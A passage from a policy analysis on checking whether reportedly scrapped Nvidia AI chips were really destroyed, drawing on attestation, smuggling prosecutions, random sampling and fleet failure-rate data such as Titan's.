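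Nvidia calls the procedure that uses these keys "attestation". The verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings, combines them with the random number, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the one in the fuses. The verifier checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates up to Nvidia's own, and confirms that Nvidia hasn't revoked any of them. It also compares the fingerprints with Nvidia's reference values. Because the random number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old reply.

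Nvidia designed attestation for customers who want to know that their data is being processed on a genuine chip with unaltered firmware. Someone verifying a scrapping claim mainly needs to know which chip replied. A chip with unfamiliar firmware may fail the comparison with the reference values, but it is still the same chip.

A correct reply proves that a chip with the right key exists somewhere, but that chip may not be the one being inspected. An owner could present a dummy and secretly pass the inspector's question to the real chip in another city. Inspectors can prevent this by plugging the chip into their own test server in a room with no network connection. A well-equipped laboratory might also extract a chip's private key, but every chip has a different key, so the laboratory would have to repeat the work for each of thousands of chips.

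The verifier also needs a way to match the key to the purchase records, which list label serial numbers. Nvidia may be able to supply the match from factory data, or the owner could read both identifiers when it installs the chip. Either way, the verifier has to trust Nvidia's certificates. China might reasonably worry that the US government could force Nvidia to certify a second device under an existing identity. Chips older than the H100 mostly lack this kind of attestation, so a fleet that includes them would need other checks.

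Attestation is least useful for damaged chips, which are the ones owners are most likely to scrap. To sign a reply, a chip needs power, a connection to a host computer, and enough undamaged circuitry to run its security firmware. An H100 with one bad memory stack may still be able to sign, but one with a cracked die can't. A burnt-out power component on the board can also stop a working chip package from replying. So when a chip doesn't reply, the verifier can't tell whether it is beyond repair, easily repairable, or a different chip.

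Moving each package to a working test board would reveal some of the repairable chips, but testing 12,000 packages this way would be slow. Reading every chip's identity regularly while it is in service is easier. Together with the error logs, those readings would show which chip failed and when, but they would not show that the dead object in the storeroom is that chip.

### Labels in the Super Micro case

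The Super Micro smuggling case suggests that labels are easy to move. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three men charged in March 2026 had a Southeast Asian company buy the servers, then sent large numbers of them on to China. To deceive Super Micro's compliance staff, they allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real servers.

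Super Micro audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Some of the replicas reappeared at a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Prosecutors say that the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men doing this.

Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported that the stickers came from the real servers, but the Justice Department doesn't say where they came from. The difference would matter to an investigator because removing the real stickers would mean the servers reached China without them, while printing copies could make the same number turn up in two countries. The Justice Department says the men staged the replicas "in an attempt to pass" the Commerce inspection, but doesn't say whether the inspectors believed what they saw.

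Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reports that the court delayed Liaw's trial to March 2027. The charges against Liaw and Chang are still allegations, and Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

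If the account is accurate, an inspector who counted stickers could have recorded thousands of servers in warehouses that held none. The case doesn't show whether anyone can fake a device identity, because the replicas didn't work and had no identity to read. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, also describes a "friendly" auditor and false leases for data-center space.

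An inexpensive precaution might have made the replicas harder to reuse. Super Micro's auditors could have put their own tamper-evident seals on the servers they saw in August and shared the seal numbers with the Commerce Department. Anyone reusing the replicas would then have had to explain why the seals were broken or no longer matched the servers' serial numbers.

Smugglers may also remove labels without reusing them. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, describes a separate case that he investigated as a Commerce Department agent. In May 2025, agents visited a New Jersey warehouse and saw people hiding the origin of Nvidia chips with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently a fake company. Export paperwork in the scheme described such goods as adapters. For another batch, the defendant allegedly told an employee to leave the fake labels off because they might look suspicious, so the employee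 only removed Nvidia's labels.

The Commerce Department detained the chips from the New Jersey warehouse. One of the alleged conspirators, who thought an undercover agent had stolen them, offered $1 million for their release but insisted on an inspection first, and six people came to look at the chips. This suggests that the smugglers also weren't willing to rely on labels.

A missing label is a bigger problem than a false one when inspectors check a scrapping claim. If customs officers find an unlabeled H100 board, they can't compare it with a list of destroyed boards until someone reads the number stored on the board or the identifier in the chip.

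### Chips that turn up again

Serial numbers are much better at disproving a scrapping claim than at confirming one. If an owner reports that it destroyed a particular board in 2025, and the board is running somewhere in 2026, the verifier can conclude that the report was wrong without estimating failure rates or judging the recycler's honesty. This is how Apple discovered that its recycler had not shredded every device.

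A recent example with AI hardware comes from Chinese loan documents. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg News report from November 2026, describes filings by a bank that lent 96 million yuan to Shanghai Shuoyao. The collateral included an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack, which contains 72 advanced AI chips and has never been legal to ship to China without a US license. The filings included the rack's serial number and listed its location as a Shanghai data center.

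Bloomberg's reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, and gave a model name that matched this type of rack. The reporters then asked Gigabyte who had bought the rack and when. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy, so they could not use the number to identify the customer who had let the rack go.

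As far as the report shows, nobody had claimed to have scrapped this rack. If its first buyer ever made that claim, Gigabyte's sales records and the Chinese filing would together be strong evidence against it. They would not quite disprove it, because the database confirmed only that Gigabyte had made a rack with that number, and a dishonest borrower could have copied the number from a rack in another country. The rack also has a single number for its 72 chips, so the number can't show whether they are the ones Gigabyte installed.

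The serial number became public because the bank wanted to know what hardware secured its loan. Smugglers sometimes have to identify their hardware accurately to get such loans. But a second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, listed 32 servers with H200 chips, or 256 chips at the usual eight per server, and gave no serial numbers, which made them harder to trace. The filings also cover only hardware that companies pledged for loans.

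Prices can expose a misdescribed shipment that has no useful serial number. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan received $11 million of goods from Malaysia that a customs document described as "storage chassis". They cost $264,108 each, far too much for a storage chassis but about right for a server with Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The price is good evidence that someone misdescribed the goods, but it doesn't identify the individual servers.

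Chips that someone claimed to have scrapped could turn up in several other places.

| Place | Who could see the identifier | How a hidden chip can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty claim | Chipmaker or server builder | The holder doesn't file a claim |
| Software reports or attestation requests | Chipmaker or software supplier | The data center stays offline |
| Resale | Dealer or buyer | The seller removes the label |
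| Loan or insurance document | Lender or insurer | The holder doesn't borrow, or lists no numbers |
| Customs seizure | Government | The chip doesn't cross a border again |

Warranty claims probably reveal few serial numbers of smuggled chips. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it provides no service or repairs for restricted chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Someone with smuggled H100s therefore has little reason to send a broken one back and reveal its number. They would more likely use an independent repair shop, which may not report serial numbers to anyone.

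Seizures give the clearest answer because the government has the board and can switch it on. The fake labels in New Jersey wouldn't mislead an official who could read the identity inside each chip. But seizures happen while chips are in transit, and a party that hides its own chips in its own country never has to send them through customs.

These checks require a list of the chips that were reportedly destroyed. A verifier could give the list to manufacturers, lenders and customs agencies, and could also ask Nvidia to revoke the listed chips' certificates. Any chip that had not been destroyed would still run, but customers who used attestation would get a warning.

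A match can have an innocent explanation, such as a mistyped digit or a warranty return that the owner listed as scrapped and the seller later refurbished. The chip's reappearance shows the record of destruction was wrong, but the verifier still has to find out who made the entry and whether the error was deliberate.

### Chips that never turn up

An owner may point out that none of its scrapped chips has reappeared. How much this should reassure a verifier depends on what a cheat would have done with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recycler secretly sold 2,000 chips to hundreds of buyers, and that each chip independently had a one in 1,000 chance of turning up somewhere that checks the list. The chance that at least one would turn up is

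1 − 0.999^2,000 = 86%

so after a few years without a match, the verifier could begin to doubt that this had happened.

Now suppose that a state put all 2,000 chips in one guarded building with no internet connection. They would probably be discovered all together, perhaps because an employee talked, or not at all. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a verifier who initially saw a 30% chance that the chips were hidden this way would still see a chance of about 29% after finding no matches. Chips in storage are even less likely to be discovered. The lack of matches is therefore some evidence against careless resale but almost none against deliberate hiding by a state, which is the more dangerous possibility.

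### Checking a random sample

A verifier who waits for chips to reappear depends on luck, so Shavit and Baker both proposed random inspections in 2023. In Shavit's proposal, the verifier chooses chips from a register of owners and asks the owners to present them for inspection. Baker adapted the method nuclear inspectors use to check samples from a declared inventory. Both proposals mainly concern chips that still exist, but the same sampling arithmetic works for scrapped chips if the owner or recycler has kept their remains.

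The formula for checking a batch before destruction can be turned around for this purpose. If a share f of the records is false, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all true is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Suppose the remains of all 10,000 recorded chips in the worked case are in a storeroom. Inspectors choose 300 at random and find that each is the chip on the record. They can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 100 of the records (1%) are false, because if more than 100 were false, the chance of 300 clean results would have been less than 5%.

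| Clean checks | Highest plausible share of false records (95% confidence) | Chips out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

If inspectors find no substitutes, the 95% upper limit on the share of false records is roughly three divided by the number of chips checked, so halving it takes twice as many checks. Finding one substitute among 300 chips raises the limit from about 100 false records in 10,000 to about 160, with a best estimate of about 33. Inspectors would probably then stop sampling and examine everything from the same recycler.

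The calculation requires a random draw that the owner can't predict or influence. The owner first commits to a final list of the 10,000 chips and their places in the storeroom. Each side then writes down a secret number and seals it in an envelope. They open both envelopes together, add the numbers, and put the total into an agreed formula that picks the 300 chips. Neither side can steer the result if each seals its number before seeing the other's.

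Inspectors must also draw chips individually rather than by the pallet. Suppose the remains are on 100 pallets of 100 chips, and ten of the pallets contain only substitutes. If inspectors save time by examining all 300 chips on three pallets, they have about a 73% chance of missing all ten bad pallets. If they draw 300 chips one by one from the whole storeroom, they are virtually certain to find a substitute.

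Inspectors shouldn't accept excuses for chips the owner can't show. If the owner says it can't find ten of the 300 chips, inspectors should count those ten as false, because a cheating owner would claim to have lost exactly the chips it couldn't show. Ten failures would raise the limit to more than 500 chips.

A check also has to recognize a substitute when it sees one. If inspectors notice only a share s of the substitutes they examine, the chance of finding at least one falls to

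1 − (1 − sf)^n

If inspectors notice only half of the false records they check, 300 clean checks allow up to about 200 false records instead of 100. If they notice one in ten, the limit is about 1,000. If they only read stickers, and the owner has moved the stickers to dead H100s that it bought cheaply, they will notice none, however many they check.

Scrapped chips are hard to identify reliably because a chip that no longer works can't produce a cryptographic signature. Inspectors would have to combine weaker evidence. They could read the number stored on the board, if that part still works, and ask Nvidia who bought it. They could also compare the code on the package with the purchase date, since a chip made in 2025 can't have been bought in 2023. A laboratory might be able to open a few packages and examine the fuses in the die, but this would be a research project, not a routine inspection.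 The evidence would be much stronger if the owner had recorded each chip's device identity, then drilled through the silicon in front of a witness and sealed the package in a numbered bag.

Most recyclers have no reason to keep any remains. If the 10,000 chips went through a shredder and a smelter, inspectors can draw a random sample only from the paperwork. They might find mistakes and crude forgeries, but s could be close to zero for a careful fraud, and then the 1% limit doesn't apply. Inspectors also can't learn anything from the sample about the 2,000 chips that never had a recycler's record, because those chips weren't in the draw.

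Inspectors can also check whether any working chips are on the list of scrapped ones. They would need to choose positions in the racks and read the device identity of whatever is there, because the party's own list of working chips would leave out any hidden ones. Suppose the party is secretly running 2,000 "scrapped" H100s among the 88,000 in its declared data centers. About one chip in 45 would then be on the scrapped list, and 300 readings would give inspectors a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. This check would make the declared sites a much less attractive hiding place, but inspectors would need access to every rack, and they would not find chips in a building the party had never declared.

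## How many chips should have failed

A verifier can estimate how many of 100,000 H100s normally break in three years without tracing any of the 12,000 missing chips in the worked case. If about 12,000 normally break, the claim is unremarkable, but if only 3,000 do, the party needs another explanation for the other 9,000. Some of those could be working chips that the owner retired because newer ones were cheaper to run. The calculation here covers only permanent failures, which require the owner to replace the chip rather than reset it.

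### From one chip to a fleet

Reliability engineers describe a chip's prospects with two functions. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the chip is still working at age t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the rate at which chips that have reached age t fail. The two are linked by

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If 3% of the surviving chips fail every year, the share still working after three years is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 91.3%.

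Real hazard rates change with age. Chips with hidden manufacturing defects tend to fail soon after installation. The survivors then fail at a low and fairly steady rate until parts start to wear out, when the rate rises again. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve because of its shape. The server maker RDP warns buyers in *The First 90 Days of an AI Cluster* (2026) that the failure rate will be highest in the first 90 days, until wear-out begins years later.

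Analysts often model one part of the bathtub with the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

Here η is the age by which 63% of the chips have failed. The hazard falls with age if the shape parameter β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. The table shows projected losses over three years, under different values of β, for a fleet of 100,000 chips that lost 3,000 in its first year.

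| β | Hazard rate | Failed after one year | Failed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls with age | 3,000 | 5,100 |
| 1 | Constant | 3,000 | 8,700 |
| 1.5 | Rises with age | 3,000 | 14,600 |
| 2 | Rises faster | 3,000 | 24,000 |

So even a perfect record of the first year would leave a verifier unsure whether 12,000 losses in three years were too many.

Most chips in any data set are still working when the data end. Statisticians call such observations censored: they know that the chip lasted at least that long, but not when it will fail. Leaving the censored chips out would make the fleet look terrible, and treating them as if they would never fail would make it look too good. The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids both mistakes by multiplying the survival rates of successive periods, counting in each period only the chips still under observation:

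S(t) ≈ product of (1 − failures ÷ chips under observation)

Say that an owner has records for 1,000 chips. Twenty fail in their first year. Another 480 are only a year old, so the records don't cover their second year. Of the remaining 500, 25 fail in the second year. Dividing the 45 failures by 1,000 chips gives 4.5%, which understates the chance of failing within two years. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, so that chance is about 6.9%.

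A chip can also fail in more than one way, and whichever fault comes first prevents the others. Min, Wang and Chen (2026), in *SSH-Net*, a paper on predicting when processors will fail, set out the standard treatment of these "competing risks". Each type of fault k has its own hazard rate h_k(t), the rates add up to the overall hazard, and the share of chips that fault k has killed by age t is

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_k(u) S(u) du

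If memory faults alone would disable 10% of a fleet and connection faults alone would independently disable 10%, together they would disable 19%, because 1% of the chips would have both. Retirements and failures overlap in the same way. A chip that its owner sells in the second year can't fail in the owner's fleet in the third, so a party that says it retired many chips early should also report fewer failures.

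To get from one chip to a fleet, the verifier groups the chips by purchase date and adds up the expected losses of each group:

expected failures = sum of nᵢ × (1 − S(aᵢ))

where nᵢ is the number of chips in group i and aᵢ is their age. At 3% a year, 100,000 chips bought three years ago should have lost about 8,700. If the party had instead bought 40,000 three years ago, 30,000 two years ago and 30,000 last year, the expected loss would be about 6,200. A party could therefore make 2,500 extra losses look normal by exaggerating the age of its fleet, though the seller's invoices would contradict it.

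### Titan

The best public record of processor failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from late 2012 until August 2019. It held 18,688 Nvidia K20X processors, forerunners of the H100, each on its own board. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues published the data in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020). The data cover more than 100,000 processor-years and list each processor's serial number, location, type of failure and time in service.

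A laboratory official told Oak Ridge Today that connectors between Titan's two types of processor contained too much gold, which weakened the solder and caused cracks. There were about 20,000 of these connectors. Once engineers had dealt with such early defects, about one processor failed a week, when the laboratory had expected one a day, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*.

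Failures began rising in the middle of 2015. By 2016 uncorrectable memory errors had crashed 47 jobs in two months, compared with 58 in the whole previous year, and at worst Titan lost an average of 12 processors a day. Late that year Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the machine's builder, Cray, traced the problem to a manufacturing fault on the board rather than in the processor chip. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of the study, gives the cause as silver sulfide corrosion of a resistor.

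The laboratory couldn't easily repair the boards. Nvidia no longer made that model, but it eventually found or manufactured enough to replace 9,500 boards by July 2017. The table converts the failure counts from Zimmer and colleagues into annual rates per processor.

| Period or group | Failures | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to mid-2015 | 1 a week | 0.3% |
| At the peak, 3.5 years into service | 12 a day | 23% |
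| 9,500 newer boards after the replacement | 1 a day | 4% |
| 9,188 older boards after the replacement | 5 a day | 20% |

These rates are probably a little too high for permanent failures, since a healthy processor can also suffer an occasional memory error. But the rise was real, and a cheap resistor caused it. A verifier that used the first two and a half years to predict the following years would have expected about 300 failures in six years, and would then have accused an honest laboratory of hiding thousands of processors.

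Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analyzed a cleaned version of the records. They left out boards installed from 2016 onward, because few of those had failed and they failed for different reasons. Of the remaining 19,319 boards, 22% had a recorded failure. For 3,093 boards, the first failure was a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. For another 1,127, it was going "off the bus", meaning the host computer lost contact with the board. The other 15,099 were censored, meaning that no failure had been recorded by the time observation of them ended. Both types of failure were signs of the bad resistor and often led to replacement.

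The 22% understates how likely a board was to fail if nobody replaced it. Oak Ridge took out 9,500 boards, of which at most 4,220 can have had a recorded failure, so it must have removed more than 5,000 that hadn't failed yet. The Kaplan-Meier estimate can allow for boards that leave early, but only if they are no more likely to fail than the ones that stay. Oak Ridge chose boards that Nvidia's model had marked as likely to fail, and at the peak that model was over 90% accurate. A commercial fleet's records will similarly understate the failure rate if its technicians replace suspect chips before they break.

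Min and colleagues also found that the double-bit errors came in two waves. The first peaked at around 3.5 years, close to the peak for off-the-bus failures. A single Weibull curve has at most one peak, so they had to combine two curves. They suspect two separate causes, although the data don't show what those were.

A processor's position in Titan also strongly affected its risk of failure. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of processors. Zimmer and colleagues report that processors in the top cage failed sooner and more often, and identify heat as the main cause. Oak Ridge National Laboratory adds that failures depended on distance from the cool air and on how the scheduling software distributed the work. Statisticians have since found the link between position and heat so reliable that *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) uses a cabinet's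 row and column as a substitute for its temperature.

A verifier can use the party's cooling and workload to estimate how many failures are normal, since two honest owners of the same chip can have quite different failure rates. If the party reports where each failed chip sat, the verifier can also check whether the failures cluster in the hot spots, as they should. Failures spread evenly over every rack would suggest that someone chose the serial numbers arbitrarily instead of recording real failures.

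### Newer chips

Titan's exact failure rates are a poor guide to a modern fleet, because its processors were several generations older than the H100 and their main fault was unrelated to the silicon. Researchers and operators have published plenty about H100 errors, but very little about how many H100s fail permanently.

The closest thing to a scientific study is *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which covers Delta, a University of Illinois system with 608 H100s, observed for 146 days up to March 2025. The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as the older A100s in the same system, which works out to about 10% per chip per year. An H100 has spare rows of memory and can switch to one when a row goes bad. This and other recovery features dealt with 92% of the errors, leaving an unrecovered error rate of about 0.8% per chip per year. The H100s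 had very few errors in other components.

Even the 0.8% isn't a rate of permanent failure, because Delta's engineers replace a chip only when its errors keep coming back. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, counts errors because a running system has to deal with each one, whether the underlying fault is permanent or temporary. That count is meant for people trying to keep a training run going, but a verifier needs to know how many chips were scrapped.

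Delta's data also cover too few H100s over too short a time to establish how often they fail permanently. Its 608 H100s add up to about 243 chip-years. If 1% of H100s failed permanently each year, Delta should have lost two or three of them, and if 3% did, about seven. Luck could easily account for the difference. The chips were also water-cooled, averaged only 37°C and were busy 41% of the time, which put them under less strain than many AI chips.

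Error rates from commercial operators can be a misleading guide to how many chips fail permanently. In a discussion of *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy*, thundergolfer, who wrote it, says an H100 averages 50 days between critical errors. At that rate, the fleet in the worked case would have had about 2.2 million critical errors in three years, or 22 per chip. Nearly all of them must have ended with a reset.

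The most often quoted figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. Meta used 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory contributed to failures*, a Tom's Hardware forum thread, attributes 148 of them to faulty processors and 72 to their memory. Scaled to a year, the 148 processor faults equal 6% of the chips. Adding the memory faults gives 9%, and adding some smaller categories, as one commenter did, gives 11%. But these figures count interruptions, and some of the chips went back into use afterward. The hardware was also new at the time and running one exceptionally demanding job.

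*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous compilation, tries to estimate permanent failures from such figures. It assumes that about half of the interruptions needed a new chip, which gives a central estimate of 4% a year and a cautious one of 6%. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026), Hoffman and Smith of Nvidia say that with more than 10,000 chips, even a 0.01% failure rate guarantees a failure every day. One failure a day among 10,000 chips is about 3.7% a year, but they use the 0.01% rate to illustrate scale and don't say that every failure is permanent.

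Other figures are much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. AI servers also contain fans, power supplies and network cards, so a verifier can't work out from a general hardware rate how many AI chips failed. The most pessimistic claim, in Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, comes from an unnamed Google architect who expects AI chips to last only one to three years. If that were right, most of the party's chips would have failed by now, and a claim of 12,000 would be suspiciously low.

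Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, says the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips are still fully used, according to BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. This is good evidence that AI chips needn't wear out in three years, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because it covers only the chips that survived.

There is even less evidence for the newest hardware. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems link 72 chips in a single rack, and Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that operators must now consider faults that affect several connected trays at once. In a few years, anyone checking scrapping claims will need to know whether such faults destroy chips or only interrupt them.

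### The expected number in the worked case

A permanent failure rate of 1% to 3% a year is a reasonable assumption for a fleet of H100s without a serious defect, though the evidence for it is thin. The table shows the expected number of failures among 100,000 chips over three years at those rates and at the two rates in the anonymous compilation. The standard deviation measures how much the total would vary by chance if each chip failed independently.

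| Annual failure rate | Expected failures in three years | Standard deviation | Claimed losses left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,970 | 54 | 9,030 |
| 2% | 5,881 | 74 | 6,119 |
| 3% | 8,733 | 89 | 3,267 |
| 4% | 11,526 | 101 | 474 |
| 6% | 16,942 | 119 | None |

If each of n chips has a probability p of failing within three years, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(np(1 − p)). This stays below 100 throughout the assumed range, so bad luck can't explain the claim. If the true rate were 3%, a loss of 12,000 would be almost 37 standard deviations above the expected number. Almost all the uncertainty is about the rate, since moving it from 1% to 3% changes the expected number by nearly 5,800.

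Chips don't always fail independently. A burst pipe can ruin a whole server, and technicians who open a cabinet may replace several boards on the same visit. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) notes that Titan's layout gave its operators opportunities to coordinate replacements in this way. If every failure took out a group of g chips, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of √g. At a 3% failure rate, it would be about 250 chips if eight-chip servers failed as a unit and about 760 if 72-chip racks did. Both are still small compared with the 5,800.

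If 4.2% of the chips failed each year, ordinary breakage would account for all 12,000 losses. That rate is only slightly above the assumed range and almost equal to the anonymous compilation's central estimate. A Titan-style defect could account for far more losses. The verifier therefore can't rule out the claim, but it can ask the party whether its failure rate was unusually high or several thousand of the chips were lost in some other way.

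### Finding the party's own rate

The party's maintenance logs are the obvious source of failure data. A useful log would, like the Titan data, list each chip's serial number, position, installation date, last working date and type of fault. A verifier could calculate a Kaplan-Meier curve from such a log and check whether its shape makes physical sense. The verifier should also analyse each purchase separately, as Min and colleagues did, because one batch may have a defect that another lacks.

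Warranty returns are better evidence because the supplier keeps its own record of them. An owner whose $31,000 chip breaks under warranty would normally ask for a new one. If the owner is honest, early failures should therefore appear as returned chips matched by replacements, and the number of chips in service should hardly fall. In the worked case it fell by 12,000. The party might have let the warranty lapse, or Nvidia might have refused to service chips that the party wasn't supposed to have, but a party that threw away thousands of broken chips without asking for replacements should have to explain why.

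Nvidia's published accounts are much less useful than its individual warranty records. Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026) reports that the company's warranty payments rose about tenfold between 2024 and 2025, and TweakTown gives the totals as $81 million and $894 million. Claims rose from about 0.2% of sales at the start of 2025 to 0.9% in the last quarter. These percentages aren't failure rates, because they divide payments for chips sold over several years by one quarter's revenue. PC Gamer's *Nvidia spent 1003 percent more on warranty claims in 2025* (2026) also points out that rising prices make each claim more expensive. The accounts don't separate AI chips from gaming cards either.

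Orders for spare parts provide another check. An owner that expects 250 boards to fail every month has to keep hundreds in stock, and will have paid for them, received them and assigned technicians to install them. If the owner bought only enough spares for a 1% failure rate and never ran short, its actual rate probably wasn't 4%.

Failure rates from comparable fleets could narrow the range of expected losses most. A fleet of 20,000 H100s that lost 400 in a year gives a rate of 2%, with a chance error of about 0.1 percentage points, so a handful of cooperative owners would be enough. It would be harder to find owners whose chips come from the same batches and run equally hot. If several good matches had rates between 1.5% and 2.5%, the expected loss in the worked case would be between about 4,400 and 7,300, a range half as wide as the original. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer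 Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that field studies of disks and memory have found failure rates well above what vendors specify, so a manufacturer's specification isn't a good substitute for fleet data.

### Hiding chips among the failures

A party that understands this calculation won't claim 12,000 failures. Suppose its chips fail at 1% a year and it knows the verifier will accept any rate up to 3%. It can report 8,700 failures when only about 3,000 chips have broken, and keep the other 5,800. Training on those chips would reach the draft treaty's limit in about two days. The removals would be hard to notice day to day, because about three chips a day would break and technicians would secretly remove only another five.

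If every owner were allowed the same maximum failure rate, those with excellent cooling and careful technicians could hide the most chips, because their true failure rates would be furthest below the maximum. They could hide even more by repairing broken chips after writing them off. Owners would also know what rate to declare. If the maximum were 3% and several unrelated fleets all reported losses just under it, the verifier should suspect that they had based their reports on the limit rather than on actual failures.

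The party can also copy the pattern of its own real failures. It can take chips from the hottest positions, time the removals to fit a believable bathtub curve, and add a few weeks of false memory errors to the logs before each chip disappears. Forging the records of 5,800 chips this way would take sustained effort from skilled people, any of whom might talk, but the forgery would not show in the totals.

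A bolder party could claim losses far above the normal range and blame a bad component, as Oak Ridge honestly did. That claim is easier to test. Titan's defect left evidence at three organizations, and Nvidia helped diagnose it and supplied thousands of replacements. A party that says it lost 10% of its fleet to a defect isn't very believable if it never complained to the manufacturer. Other customers with boards from the same production run should have had the same trouble. If the party kept the failed boards, a laboratory should also be able to find the defect in them, because a corroded resistor remains visible long after the board fails.

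Once inspectors have access to the 88,000 chips still in service, they can measure the party's failure rate. If the true rate is 2%, they should see about 1,760 failures in the next year, give or take about 40. If the party had claimed that all 12,000 missing chips failed, that claim would imply about 3,700 failures a year. To match that, it would have to deliberately break roughly 1,900 working chips a year, which would cost about $60 million if they were worth as much as new ones in 2025. Running the chips hotter would raise the failure rate in a way that is harder to notice, but inspectors could measure the temperature.

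A sudden drop in failures when inspectors arrive would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove that the party invented the earlier failures. Titan's failure rate fell after Oak Ridge replaced the worst boards, and any fleet's rate may fall as its weakest chips fail. If the earlier failures were real, the drop should begin when the owner fixed the problem or when few defective chips were left. The party would have a harder time explaining a drop that coincided only with the inspectors' arrival.

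## How many working chips an owner would retire, and what broken ones are worth

In the worked case, failure rates of 1% to 3% a year leave about 3,300 to 9,000 of the 12,000 missing chips unexplained. The party may say it scrapped those chips while they still worked, because newer ones were better value. Owners do retire working hardware, but at 2026 prices, shredding a chip is much harder to justify than taking it out of a rack.

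### When it pays to switch off a working chip

The purchase price doesn't affect the decision, because the owner has already spent that money. It should keep a chip running for another year if

R − C > B + L

R is the revenue the chip will earn over the year, and C is the cost of its power, space and upkeep. B is the profit the owner could make by using the same power and rack space for something else. L is the resale value the chip will lose during the year. A company that uses its own chips can set R to what it would pay to rent the same computing power elsewhere.

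The table shows R − C, calculated from rents and running costs that Zeoli (2026) collected in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*. The calculation assumes that customers rent each chip 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year. The A100 is the model before the H100.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $1.02–1.58 | $2.35 |
| Running cost per hour | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Yearly income after running costs | $3,800–7,200 | $12,000 |

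Zeoli estimated the 40 cents for an A100 and used the same figure for an H100, which draws more power. If an H100 cost twice that to run, its owner would still make about $9,500 a year. One-year contracts for H100s hit their lowest price, $1.70 an hour, in October 2025, and even at that price and the doubled cost, a chip earned about $8,000 a year more than it cost to run. The party therefore never had a reason to switch off an H100 because of running costs alone, unless those costs were more than four times Zeoli's figure.

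Rents have since risen. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35% between January and October 2026, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% from the same data provider. Both report that even A100 rents rose. Rising rents also keep L small. Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier.

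That leaves B, which can be large when power is scarce. CoreWeave (2026), a company that rents out AI chips, said in September that it was signing three- to six-month contracts for new capacity at about $40 million a year per megawatt. Assuming an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, one megawatt can run about 714 of them, which earn about $8.5 million a year after running costs. Zeoli puts the full cost of an installed H100 at $40,000, or about $29 million per megawatt. Even if new hardware costs twice that per megawatt, the cost spread over five years is about $11 million a year. The owner would do much better by replacing its H100s, as long as prices stayed near $40 million.

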